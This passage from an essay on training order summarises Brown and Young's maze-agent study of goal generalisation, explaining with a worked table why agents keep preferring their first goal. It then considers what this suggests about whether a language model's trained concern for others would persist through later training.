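Researchers can study the order of training more systematically in small simulated agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second goal. Afterwards, each agent entered mazes with two objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

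After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even those that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, every feature's value starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn.

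| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the second stage starts, a red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.5, which it divides equally between red and diamond. The value of a cross doesn't change because no crosses appear. At the end, a red diamond is worth 1.00 and a red cross 1.25, so the agent still prefers its old goal to the one it has just learned.

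The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87% for a version that used both stages but ignored their order. The order therefore usually mattered much less than the full list of goals.

If concern for others behaved like the maze agents' preference for a cross, it would survive later training on tasks that affect only the user. But the goals in these mazes were coloured shapes, and no stage punished an agent for reaching its old goal. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and every agent used the same kind of network. Language models seem to keep their preferences less reliably, since gpt-oss-20b's preference for America weakened during unrelated training.

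Further training of this kind has no real human counterpart. The closest comparison is the American panel, in which participants' slider scores stayed moderately stable over four years of ordinary life. But nobody paid those participants to ignore other people's interests in thousands of consecutive decisions, so their stability doesn't show how much opposing reward a model's trained concern would withstand.
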